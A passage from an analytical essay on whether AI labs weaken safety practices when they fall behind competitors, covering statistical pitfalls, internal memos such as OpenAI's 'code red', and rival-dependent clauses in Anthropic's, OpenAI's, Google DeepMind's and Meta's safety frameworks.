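The average safety score is 2.5 after a lag of four months and 2 after a lag of five. The equation would therefore give a *β* of −0.5 and seem to confirm the hypothesis, although the lab had only returned to normal. Following the lab for more periods would reduce this error, but three editions of an index are too few.

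Researchers can look for this problem by testing whether a lab's future lag predicts its present safety. Future position can't cause present behaviour, so if safety scores in one half-year are closely related to lags in the next, probably either safety is affecting position or managers anticipate a change in position.

It also helps to date decisions instead of releases. If a rival's release overtook a lab, it could explain why the lab's managers shortened a test a week later, but not why they shortened one a month earlier, unless they knew the release was coming.

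### Internal alarms

Unlike scores and dates, documents can show what managers believed about their lab's position and why they acted. In early December 2025, about two weeks after Google's Gemini 3 Pro took first place on the ECI, Sam Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI. In a memo, he told staff to focus on improving ChatGPT, even if that delayed other projects such as advertising. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December and regained the lead.

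At the time of the memo, OpenAI was 3.0 ECI points, or about two and a half months, behind Google. The memo shows that OpenAI's managers took the gap seriously, so its date is a good one for an event study. But moving staff from advertising to the chatbot shows only that OpenAI tried harder, as the disk-drive makers did when they were behind, not that it accepted more risk of harm.

A document would support the hypothesis if it showed managers cutting safety work because they thought the lab was behind. For example, just after a rival's release, managers might write that they are cutting a model's testing from six weeks to three because the rival is ahead. A message in which they acknowledged being behind but kept the six weeks, despite requests to release sooner, would be evidence against the hypothesis. If managers thought they were ahead but cut testing because a rival was catching up,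 that would support the claim that close races make everyone less safe.

### Policies that depend on rivals

Several labs' safety policies take rivals into account. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks compared their own models' risks with those of competitors' models, or implied that they did. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. If a competitor has already released an equally dangerous model with weak safeguards, a company can argue that weakening its own safeguards adds little risk.

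Williams and colleagues raise several objections to this argument. A company can't easily find out how good a rival's safeguards are. A criminal may not know about the riskier model, or may combine two models to do something neither could do alone. And harm from accidents grows with the number of people who use poorly protected models. If every company matched the least careful one, safety would fall across the industry, and the fall would appear as a period effect in the within-lab equation.

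Anthropic's policy has since changed the most. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original version committed the company to pause if its safeguards weren't ready for the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, makes some commitments depend on the company's position in the race and on how safe its rivals are. These commitments apply mainly to models that could replace Anthropic's research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

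| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It clearly leads, and no rival will soon have such a model | Delay until it can strongly argue that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every rival with such a model has strong safety measures | Match or exceed their overall safety, and delay if necessary |
| It has no clear lead, and at least one rival lacks strong safety measures | No specific commitment to delay |

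This policy comes close to stating the hypothesis as a company rule, because Anthropic promises more caution when it leads. But a plan isn't evidence of what Anthropic would do. Anthropic also says in the policy that it would strongly consider pausing in situations these commitments don't cover.

Anthropic attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reported. One executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Yet Anthropic's best public model was only 0.3 ECI points behind OpenAI's, and its staff gained access to Mythos Preview on the day it published the new policy. Because the lab was about level on public models and probably ahead on unreleased ones, this case supports the close-race claim better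 than the claim that falling behind makes a lab less safe.

OpenAI's policy has a different trigger. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The clause doesn't require OpenAI to be behind. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, then announce the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. If OpenAI ever used the clause, the announcement would give researchers a date and a reason for the change. The terms may change, because OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026.

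Google DeepMind's and Meta's 2025 frameworks can allow a lagging lab to use weaker safeguards even if it is in no hurry. Under its framework, Google DeepMind may lower security for a model that isn't meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. Under Meta's, a model reaches the "critical" level only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". That is hard to say of a model a year behind, since an attacker could use a stronger one. If a dataset recorded only the weaker safeguards, the lab would seem to be cutting corners to catch up. A risk assessment that gave the model's small added danger as the reason would count against that interpretation, while one that cited a rival's release date would support it.

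Researchers see only some of these documents. Lawsuits and leaks reveal more from the large American labs than from other labs, and employees are more likely to leak a memo in which managers cut testing than one in which they keep the schedule unchanged. A collection of leaked memos could therefore make labs look more reckless than they are. A study should try to obtain the complete record of decisions about a model, including the requests that managers refused.
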